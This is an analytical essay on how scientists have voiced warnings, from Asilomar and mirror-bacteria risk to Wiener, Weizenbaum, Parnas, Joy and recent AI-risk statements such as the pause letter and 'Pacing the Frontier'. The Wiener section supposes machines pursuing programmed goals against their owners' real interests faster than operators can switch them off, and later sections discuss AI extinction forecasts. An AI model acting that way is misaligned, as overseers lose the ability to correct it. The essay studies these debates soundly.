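The participants disagreed about how dangerous the work was, but they agreed that containment should match the risk. Their statement says that, whatever the risks turned out to be, "there should be a commensurate scale of containment". Biologists who thought the danger trivial and those who thought it grave could both accept this and argue later about which level of containment an experiment needed. The participants also agreed to start with strict rules and revise them as they learned more.

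In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos calls the 1975 Asilomar meeting "incredibly messy and human" and says the participants started on guidelines only after the lawyers had mentioned liability. On 23 June 1976, NIH issued guidelines based on the meeting's proposals, with four levels of physical containment and a list of forbidden experiments. The guidelines bound scientists funded by NIH, but not private companies.

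### What Asilomar left out

A scale of containment addresses only accidents. An air lock can't stop a government that wants a weapon or settle whether parents should choose their children's genes. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, set aside both biological warfare and the alteration of human genes when he opened the meeting. The final statement has one sentence on the "serious problems" that might follow from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. Stanford had already applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976.

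Berg wrote in 2008 that Asilomar had allowed geneticists "to push research to its limits without endangering public health". Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha quote this in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, as an example of why Asilomar is a dangerous model. They object that the people who wanted to do the research also decided which questions about it counted. In *Limits of Responsibility* (2015), Hurlbut wrote about a group of biologists and ethicists who met at a retreat in Napa, California, to discuss editing human embryos, and then called for a worldwide moratorium.

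In *Molecular Politics*, Wright used archives and interviews to compare American and British policy, and explained both largely by who had power. Britain put trade unionists on its national advisory group, so there was an alternative to leaving the matter to scientists. In *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), Sheldon Krimsky also traced how a broad argument about genetic engineering narrowed to a technical one about laboratory safety. On this reading, Asilomar was boundary-work of the kind that Gieryn says protects a profession's autonomy.

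In 1974, however, silence would have protected the biologists' autonomy much better. The signers stopped some of their own experiments and asked a government agency to supervise the field. The desire to protect autonomy better explains what biologists did once cities and legislatures began to write rules. In a letter from that period, Singer wanted a federal law that would extend the NIH guidelines to all work, regardless of who funded it, and discourage differing state and local rules.

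### Attacks from both sides

Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose measurements had helped Watson and Crick work out the structure of DNA, thought the guidelines far too weak. In a letter to Science in June 1976, he asked why anyone would choose *E. coli*, a microbe that lives inside us, for such experiments. He wrote that people could stop splitting the atom, but "you cannot recall a new form of life". He had already mocked Asilomar as the first time in history that the incendiaries had formed their own fire brigade. Chargaff had been scornful of molecular biologists for years, which gave them an easy reason to discount him, even though his scorn had no bearing on his point about irreversibility.

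Harvard, meanwhile, was planning a laboratory for moderate-risk work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council held a hearing on the day NIH issued its guidelines, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, told the Harvard and MIT scientists there to speak plain English. The council then halted the riskier work for several months and appointed a review board of citizens, including Krimsky. The board concluded that the experiments could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. It also insisted that such decisions did not belong in "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". The city made the guidelines and the extra safeguards law in February 1977.

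Scientists who feared that laypeople would panic were wrong, at least about this citizens' board once it had months to study the matter. But critics who suspected that the scientists' safety rules were mainly self-serving have to explain why the board accepted most of them. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life*, add that the biotechnology company Biogen later chose Cambridge for a pilot plant because its rules were clear and stable, though having Harvard and MIT nearby presumably helped too.

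Some of the signers turned against their own warning. Watson wanted to end the pause by the time he reached Asilomar, and in 1978 he published "Trying to Bury Asilomar". Cohen argued in Science in 1977 that no evidence of a hazard had appeared. The signers had said they did not know whether the experiments were dangerous. But outsiders could reasonably assume that scientists would not interrupt their own careers over nothing, so the pause made the danger look better established than the signers had claimed.

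### False alarm, or a precaution that worked?

NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of the 1970s, and within a few years most experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice. A 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, had helped by concluding that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not plausibly become an epidemic germ. So had an experiment in which NIH researchers put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into that strain, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. Wright objected that the public heard a broader reassurance than the workshop had given, because some participants still wondered whether the new genes could pass to hardier strains.

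Since then, laboratories have done vast numbers of these experiments with light containment, and no known epidemic has followed, so the biologists of 1975 had overestimated the risk of most ordinary cloning. They had allowed for this possibility, writing in their statement that many of the hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect". Watson would have disagreed, but a general pause of about seven months, followed by rules that loosened as evidence came in, seems a modest burden for finding out.

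Soviet weapons scientists later used genetic engineering to make dangerous microbes resistant to antibiotics, which is close to the first type of experiment in Berg's letter, so "false alarm" is also too strong a description of the warnings. No laboratory safety code would have stopped those scientists, and Asilomar had left weapons off its agenda.

### The mirror-life warning

Fifty years after Berg's letter, biologists published another warning in Science, this time about mirror bacteria, which they might learn to make. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, and most estimates are that it will become possible in 10 to 30 years.

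Others saw the danger of mirror bacteria before the people who wanted to build them did. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes that everybody there "thought this was cool" and that no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease attended. The foundation then awarded two grants for mirror cells, worth nearly $4 million according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

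The same year, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had been studying catastrophic biological risks, began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to work on them. In 2022 Esvelt took his worries about mirror life to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had made a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted could find one. Kate Adamala, who had shared one of the 2019 grants, told Ornes she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks first. Like the climate modellers Lahsen studied, the researchers trying to make mirror life were not the best judges of their own work.

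*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) had 38 authors, including Glass, Esvelt, Relman and the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter. They argued that immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise molecules largely by shape, so a mirror bacterium might escape both. They wrote that they "cannot rule out" that it would spread through many ecosystems and cause widespread deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They also wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first.

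At Asilomar in 1975, the most encouraging idea for containment was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 considered a similar safeguard, making the bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient. They rejected it because the bacteria might evolve, somebody might make a mistake, and anyone with the bacteria could engineer the safeguard out. Their argument therefore included deliberate misuse from the start. They concluded that nobody should make mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also wanted to bar some precursors, such as a complete mirror genome, but proposed no new limits on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs.

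### Responses and objections

The response was fast, even though the danger was far off. Two of the signers reported in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders refused to pay for such work and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. In March 2026, a scientific board advising the UN Secretary-General warned that progress on mirror molecules could make mirror life cheaper to attempt. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advised the US government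 to start on laws and treaties early because they take so long.

These bodies are not fully independent of one another. The people who wrote the warning helped to found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which has money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and others. The fund asked the National Academies to hold their workshop on the subject. Matthew Nicotra, one of the 38 authors, also helped to write the strategy for Washington.

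There is little new technical evidence. Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. It is less certain that immune systems would miss them, and Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the centre told Ireland that laboratories could check this without building anything dangerous. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life.

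Glass has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Gillum and colleagues report less agreement in polls at an October 2025 workshop in Washington, whose 125 participants included biosafety officers, scientists and congressional staff. When asked how risky it would be to create mirror life, 36 per cent did not know and 34 per cent said very or extremely risky. Only 27 per cent wanted to prohibit research aimed at mirror organisms at this stage, while 31 per cent opposed a ban and 42 per cent were unsure. The organisers nevertheless list as a point of consensus that "efforts to create self-replicating mirror organisms should not" proceed. Participants may have changed their minds during the day, but the poll does not show this. They agreed much more about process, with 80 per cent saying that governments should already be considering regulation.

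Some scientists think the alarm over mirror organisms is premature. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that such organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Andy Ellington of the University of Texas ranked the danger at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants more study. Other critics point out that immune systems already cope with certain sugars that occur in both mirror forms.

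The Spanish biotechnologist Víctor de Lorenzo repeated Chargaff's complaint. He described a "firefighter-pyromaniac paradox", in which scientists light a fire, warn about it and then offer to lead in putting it out. His example was Jon Beckwith, who announced the isolation of a gene in 1969 and warned about genetic manipulation at the same press conference. Beckwith is a poor example, because he belonged to Science for the People, a radical group that wanted to take such decisions away from scientists. De Lorenzo also complained that the authors were almost all American or close to American science. That seems overstated, since some were in Brazil, China, India and Japan.

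### Compared with 1974

Both warnings named specific work that scientists should not do, so it is easy to comply with them and to check whether others have. Berg's group asked for a delay until a meeting the following year, whereas the mirror-life paper set no date and put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead.

The two warnings also differed in the evidence they offered. Berg's letter was short and had only four references, because there were few data. The mirror-life article came with a 299-page technical report, so an immunologist who disagrees can point to the step they think is wrong. That is an improvement, but a long report can also make a speculative argument look more settled than it is, and neither group had a demonstrated hazard to describe.

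Both groups gave up research of their own, but Berg's group arguably gave up more. They put off experiments that their laboratories could already do and that rivals were ready to do. Adamala and her colleagues gave up an aim that was at least a decade away, and they wrote that most work on ordinary synthetic cells and mirror molecules should continue. Their change of mind is still good evidence of sincerity, since some of them had spent years on the goal. But they gave up less than the phrase "gave up their research" implies, and everyone's compliance so far is weak evidence that they would still comply if a mirror cell were within reach.

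The harder disagreement is over the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. Adamala would set the limit on research there, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop mirror ribosomes as a better way to make drugs, and thinks they are far from a living organism. Fady would rather nobody built one, but told Ireland he could accept one that was never put into a cell.

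## How did earlier computer scientists warn about computing?

Biologists could name particular organisms that nobody should make, but computing offers fewer specific targets because the same machine can run a payroll or aim a missile. A computer scientist giving a warning therefore has to decide how much of the field to criticise. Norbert Wiener and Joseph Weizenbaum criticised ways of thinking as well as machines, and Bill Joy wanted to halt parts of three technologies. David Parnas made a much narrower claim, that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software for one military system.

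### Norbert Wiener

Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. After the war, a guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for the government. Wiener refused, and the Atlantic Monthly printed his reply in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*. He argued that since Hiroshima, giving out scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act" (Wiener, 1947). He wrote that the atomic scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it, and he did not want to repeat their experience. That same month, he made national news by cancelling a talk at a symposium on calculating machines because the military was paying for the event (Strand, *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*).

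The Atlantic's editor introduced Wiener as a man whose ideas had helped to win the war, which made him hard to dismiss as a crank or a pacifist. His refusal was easier to criticise. He admitted that it was a formality, since the company could get the paper from the government. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the Trotskyist paper Labor Action, called the refusal "an honorable act" but thought that Wiener's critics were more consistent in their logic, despite their lower moral standards. Wiener also wrote that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would give Americans no protection. This military forecast was well outside mathematics, and it was wrong, because later guided missiles could hit a single building or shoot down an attacking aircraft.

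His second warning was closer to his own subject. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People concluded from this belief that humans could always step in and correct a machine. His main evidence was an IBM checkers program that stopped from time to time to review its past games and change how much weight it gave to factors such as the number and mobility of its pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

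Wiener inferred that designers would lose track of how such machines reached their decisions. They might work it out eventually, but the machine would have acted long before then. An off switch would not solve this, because the operator also has to know in time that he should use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he gets no information about his body's position.

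Wiener also warned that a machine would do exactly what it was told. A factory owner who programmed his plant to make as many bottles as possible might go bankrupt with a warehouse of unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that had learned strategy from war games might pursue a win on points even if that meant losing the country. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must establish beforehand whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". AI alignment researchers still quote that sentence. The press was cruder, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil".

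Arthur Samuel of IBM, whom the checkers program had beaten, replied in Science that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that "a machine is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel knew the program better than anyone, and he addressed Wiener's argument rather than his character. But Wiener's examples don't require a machine with a will. The bottle factory ruins its owner by faithfully carrying out his intention. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" even allow for this problem, since a program could derive from a reasonable goal a step its programmer would have forbidden if he had thought of it.

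In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) turned to Wiener's state of mind, writing that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Samuel was commenting on a calmer 1952 paper in which Wiener expected computers to remain far simpler than the brain, and he faulted Wiener for underestimating them. Samuel was right that no disaster had happened by 1981, but Wiener may have grown worried because he saw computers improve after expecting little of them in 1952.

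### Joseph Weizenbaum and John McCarthy

Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA in 1966. It used simple rules to turn keywords from what a user typed into questions like those a psychotherapist might ask. His secretary had watched him build it, but according to The New Republic she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists suggested that such programs could eventually treat patients. Weizenbaum knew that ELIZA understood nothing, and the enthusiasm disturbed him.

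A decade later Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. According to RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, the book was meant to show that computers should not do certain things and that certain research should not be done. Most critics of AI at the time argued about what computers could do. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question, because even if a computer might be able to act as a judge or a therapist, it could still be wrong to let it. He argued that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, people should not give them tasks that demand wisdom. Creating ELIZA gave him special authority on how readily people are taken in by a program, but not on what a good society should permit.

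John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review titled "An Unreasonable Book". Weizenbaum replied to an early version of the review in *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), where he listed the five main points McCarthy claimed to find in the book.

- *Computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans.* Weizenbaum quoted his own page 210, which said he could see "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer might reach. He had argued that this intelligence would be alien to some human affairs, because a computer would not have grown up as a human does. McCarthy seems to have misread him here.
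- *There are tasks that computers should not be programmed to do.* McCarthy thought that a task no computer should do is a task nobody should do, and he could see no objection to machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that patients of a machine would learn to see themselves as objects. They really did disagree about this, and Weizenbaum was relying on a prediction about patients that he had not tested.
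- *Science has led people to a wrong view of the world and life.* Weizenbaum said his complaint was about treating any system of thought as the only legitimate one, whether it was science, religion or a political dogma.
- *Science is not the sole or even the main source of knowledge.* Weizenbaum asked whether McCarthy had used science to find out who his father was.
- *Certain people and institutions are bad.* Weizenbaum accepted this about the Department of Defense. He said that the AI researchers he had criticised were often wrong and sometimes irresponsible, particularly when they spoke to laypeople, which is a milder charge.

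McCarthy also attributed Weizenbaum's positions to "new left" ideology. He warned outside readers that a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT lay behind the book, a remark Weizenbaum called "bizarre and absurd". He also linked one of the book's sentences about dehumanisation to the encounter-group movement. If readers accepted these claims, they could treat Weizenbaum as a partisan with a grievance instead of a computer scientist with a finding about computers. Combe's opponents in Edinburgh had done the same kind of boundary-work.

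The review also engaged with Weizenbaum's argument. McCarthy's best objection was that Weizenbaum's moral principles would need a priesthood to apply them. Weizenbaum found this puzzling, because he had written that people don't need experts to tell them what is right. But if some research should not be done, somebody has to decide which research, and Weizenbaum's answer didn't settle who. The biologists at Asilomar, by contrast, had just produced a table of what each laboratory could do.

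The rest of the field was also divided. Bruce Buchanan, another computer scientist at Stanford, thought that readers could "benefit from the challenge to sharpen our moral criteria" (*Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan, 1976). In a review of the same title, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg called the book a mixture of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading" (Lederberg). Stanford put their reviews into a single report with McCarthy's. Lederberg had revised his review after hearing from Weizenbaum, but in an email that September, Weizenbaum (1976) complained that McCarthy seemed disinclined to "correct" his.

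Some complaints about Weizenbaum's book have lasted. Philipp Sarasin (2022), a historian with no position in AI to defend, reread it more than 40 years later and found it backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory. Weizenbaum's tone didn't help him either. He brought Goebbels into a 1983 review of a book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who called him "the Torquemada of computing" in a letter to The New York Review of Books.

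### David Parnas and missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a system to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called Star Wars, would need computers to detect a launch, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check for hits in less than half an hour. Two years later the programme's managers asked Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a panel of nine scientists on the computing problem. The panel paid its members $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). Parnas resigned on 28 June 1985, within two months of the invitation, and sent eight short essays explaining why.

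Parnas published the essays in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* for other computer scientists. An engineer can test a bridge under a few loads and trust it under the loads in between, because its behaviour changes smoothly. Software can't be trusted in this way, because one wrong character can change everything a program does, and a large program has too many possible states for anyone to test more than a tiny fraction. Programmers make large systems dependable mainly by putting them into use and repairing the failures that appear.

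Parnas argued that programmers would have no chance to correct missile defence software through realistic testing or use. Nobody could stage a realistic Soviet attack, and a simulation would include only the tricks its programmers had thought of. Soviet engineers would choose their decoys and tactics to defeat the software, and a real battle would end before anyone could find and correct an error. Parnas also considered possible remedies. Mathematical proof, for example, can show that a program meets its specification, but nobody could write a complete specification for an attack of an unknown kind.

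Parnas said that nobody could know beforehand whether the missile defense software would work, not that it would certainly fail. A government that cannot trust its missile defense has no reason to give up its missiles.

The Eastport Study Group (1986), a panel from industry, government and universities, gave the programme's official answer. It concluded that the computing and software were feasible with technology that could be developed in the next several years. But it conceded part of the problem by criticising designs that depended on tight central control. It proposed loosely connected battle stations, so that engineers could test a few and infer how the whole would behave. Parnas replied that stations sharing data and facing the same attack would not be independent. Other defenders pointed to the telephone network as a huge and reliable system, but telephone engineers had years of daily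 use to find their mistakes, and no enemy was trying to overload the network.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, founded by Californian computer scientists worried about nuclear war, was already making related arguments. One of its founders, Brian Cantwell Smith, liked to cite an early-warning radar in Greenland that mistook the rising moon for a missile attack in 1960, presumably because its designers had not considered the moon. In October 1985 the organisation co-sponsored a debate at MIT titled "Star Wars: Can the Computing Requirements Be Met?", which Bowyer (2002) later made into a teaching case. The title limited the debate to the question on which the critics had the most expertise. The organisation had members and could arrange meetings, but its opponents could easily describe it as a peace group.

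Parnas was a leading authority on how to design large programs, and he had advised the American military since 1971, as Parnas (1987) told Peace Magazine in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*. He had no moral objection to weapons work, so his background suggested, if anything, a bias in favour of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). A few SDI supporters accused its critics of speaking beyond their competence, but that accusation was hard to apply to Parnas on software, and it did not explain how anyone would test the system.

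His resignation was also testimony against interest, because he gave up a well-paid advisory post. But he kept his professorship and became famous, so it is easy to exaggerate his sacrifice. Later experiments on statements that require a sacrifice give a better idea of how much it adds to a speaker's credibility. His resignation was good evidence that he meant what he said, and the essays let other experts judge whether he was right.

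In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment largely agreed with Parnas, warning of a significant probability that the proposed missile shield would fail catastrophically when first used in a real war. By then Parnas (1988), in *SDI*, was calling the programme a violation of professional responsibility, a broader accusation that his colleagues had more reason to take personally. The United States never built the full shield, but cost and the end of the Cold War were major reasons for that.

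### Bill Joy

Joy co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, was its chief scientist, and had written software that much of the internet depended on. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) told readers of Wired that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". He dated his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake humans.

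Joy's argument depended on self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered microbe or a tiny self-copying machine could multiply out of control. Building a nuclear weapon also takes rare materials and a large organisation, whereas Joy thought small groups might be able to use the new technologies with little more than knowledge. He therefore proposed relinquishment, an agreement to stop pursuing the most dangerous kinds of knowledge, with inspections to check that people had stopped.

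Joy's position in the industry got his warning attention. Markoff (2000), reporting on the essay before it went on sale, described him as "breaking ranks" with an industry that usually congratulated itself. But none of the three technologies was his specialty, and some critics attacked him for that. The futurist Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), accused him of a "public show of ignorance" of earlier thinking about these technologies. More also called relinquishment unrealistic, which is a better objection because it addresses the proposal itself.

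In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the social theorist Paul Duguid recalled that forecasters in the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Both sides had projected the technology forward and left out the people who would regulate it, protest against it or decline to buy it. More recently, genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable until European consumers and campaigners resisted them. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) granted that self-replication posed a real challenge, but argued that "tunnel vision" made the threats look too large and the solutions too small.

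This is a good objection to Joy's sense of inevitability, but it is less convincing about self-replication, because societies usually adapt by making mistakes and correcting them, and Joy was worried about mistakes that nobody could reverse. Warnings also help societies adapt, so his essay could have been part of the process that Brown and Duguid accused him of ignoring. Relinquishment has proved less unrealistic than More thought, at least on a small scale. The biologists who stopped trying to make mirror bacteria are practising it, although Joy was asking people to give up far more than one organism.

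### Broad and narrow warnings

The four cases suggest a hypothesis about how colleagues respond to warnings. They can answer a broad warning by attacking the speaker's competence, politics or tone, and some of them will. Such attacks don't rebut a narrow warning that falls within the speaker's expertise, so opponents have to address the argument itself.

This pattern has exceptions. Samuel in 1960 and Brown and Duguid in 2000 replied to the substance of broad warnings, and even Parnas heard that the critics were out of their depth. Another explanation for the difference is that SDI's managers needed money from Congress every year and had to answer a resignation as prominent as Parnas's, whereas nobody at Stanford had to answer Weizenbaum.

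Gofman and Tamplin's dispute with the Atomic Energy Commission is a useful test case because their claim about radiation limits was narrow, numerical and within their expertise. The Commission disputed their numbers, as the hypothesis predicts, but they still lost their research programmes. A narrow warning may force an employer to answer without protecting the person who gave it. Timnit Gebru's exit from Google after a dispute over a research paper suggests the same may be true in AI.

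Narrow warnings also have a drawback, because they can leave out serious dangers. Parnas's essays would have given readers little reason to oppose a missile defence that engineers could test, however dangerous it was in other ways. If Wiener had kept to what he could demonstrate in 1960, he would have written only about machines that played checkers.

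## What do AI researchers say when they warn about AI?

Most AI researchers who have warned the public have spoken in broad terms, more like Wiener than Parnas. Parnas argued from facts about software that other programmers could check, but a researcher who says that AI could kill everyone is describing systems that nobody has built yet.

A researcher at an AI company knows some things first-hand, such as how the company behaves, what colleagues say in private, and what current models have done in tests. Claims about what later models will do are forecasts, and working at an AI company does not guarantee good ones. Inferences, for example about why a company acted as it did, fall between observation and forecast. Many warnings mix all three, so a listener who rightly trusts the speaker about the company may also trust the forecast without separate evidence.

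### Five statements and who signed them

Five group statements on AI are among the best known. Two nonprofits concerned with catastrophic risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, organised three of them, and the other two came from employees of AI companies. The counts below are early ones, from Fortune (2023) for the pause letter and from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter for the superintelligence statement. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work.

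| Statement | Request | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months | More than 1,100, including Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
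| Right to Warn, June 2024 | Let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation | 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | More than 50,000 |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Have the US government support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development | 1,171 employees of leading AI companies |

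The heads of the three leading companies signed the extinction statement, which asked them for no specific action. None of them signed the calls for a pause or a prohibition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division did sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks for the means to slow down later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That makes it an odd insider warning, because OpenAI is one of the employers it concerns.

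### Why a short statement is easier to sign

The 22-word extinction statement in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) points out that the preamble is more than twice as long. The preamble explains that the statement is short because experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many shared it.

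Each claim in a text gives somebody a reason not to sign. If a letter makes ten independent claims and an expert has a 90 per cent chance of accepting each one, the chance that the expert accepts all ten is only about 35 per cent. The extinction statement had fewer signatures than the pause letter, but the people who ran the leading companies signed the statement and not the letter. They signed because it left out how extinction might happen, how likely it was, who would be to blame and what anyone should do, so people who wanted a ban and people who intended to keep building could both accept it.

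The pause letter was several hundred words long and covered propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control of civilisation, combining a present-harm frame with something close to an extinction frame. Many experts signed it without accepting all of this. For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signers in the spring of 2023 why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A "large majority" did not envision the letter's apocalyptic scenario, though Struckman and Kupiec give no exact count.

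Some people signed the letter even though they disagreed with it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought its request and reasons were both wrong, and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. They signed to get attention from the public and regulators, or to give companies an excuse for caution. When Struckman and Kupiec asked signers what worried them, many talked about misinformation, unemployment and the concentration of power in a few firms. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few who worried most about extinction.

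About three-quarters of the emails brought no contribution, and the students had approached extra people from MIT, so nobody can work out from the replies what share of all the signers feared extinction. But the replies show that a signature is weak evidence of agreement. They also complicate the arithmetic above, because academics like Vardi evidently sign a letter if they approve of it on balance. A chief executive probably has less freedom to sign on that basis, since journalists and shareholders will hold him to the words. The organisers admitted at the time that not all signers agreed with the letter "a hundred percent", and that some people had maliciously added false names before the official release (Future of Life Institute, 2023).

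*Pacing the Frontier* is longer than the extinction statement but just as careful. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, identified the choices that made it easy to sign. The letter calls for preparing for a slowdown but not for slowing down now, uses "pacing" where earlier campaigns said "pause", and never spells out the threat to human survival. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, criticized it clause by clause as "softpedaling". He objected to its opening claim that AI could bring a much better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Engineers who thought a bridge might well collapse, he wrote, would not begin by praising the commutes it could make possible. He also thought the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking into other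 companies' computers, while many signers meant machines that replace humanity.

Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous and thought this was the right decision. He may be right about tactics, but the ambiguity leaves readers unsure what more than a thousand signers believe. Some signers went much further in their personal comments than the text did. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development".

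By one count, which Mowshowitz reproduced, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and included employees who were not researchers, so the share among researchers was presumably higher. By September the number of signatories had passed 1,300, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026).

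### Comparisons, probabilities and regret

A speaker who compares AI with the atomic bomb draws on the authority of the atomic scientists and asks for a response on the same scale. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made that request explicitly in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. He said that the world had "successfully cooperated" to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same effort.

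Hendrycks's analogy with the atomic scientists is not evidence that AI is dangerous. By 1946 people knew what a bomb had done to Hiroshima, and pandemics have killed many millions, but the catastrophe described in the extinction statement has no precedent. Hendrycks also gives the atomic scientists too much credit. They failed to get the international control they asked for, and governments later agreed on much narrower treaties.

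Leo Gao of OpenAI used the comparison more informatively in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, where he likened AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". A chain reaction runs away only if each fission sets off, on average, more than one other. The equivalent for AI is that each round of improvement makes the next one at least as large or as fast. People can dispute this claim. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects human bottlenecks and the models' uneven abilities to offset much of the gain.

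Other warnings include a probability. Replying to Coxon's thread, Hubinger, who leads alignment research at a top company, wrote that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His position gave the warning authority, and he was franker than any of the group statements, but he did not say how he arrived at the figure. The Next Web pointed out that it was one person's estimate and that subjective probabilities of unprecedented events "are not measurements".

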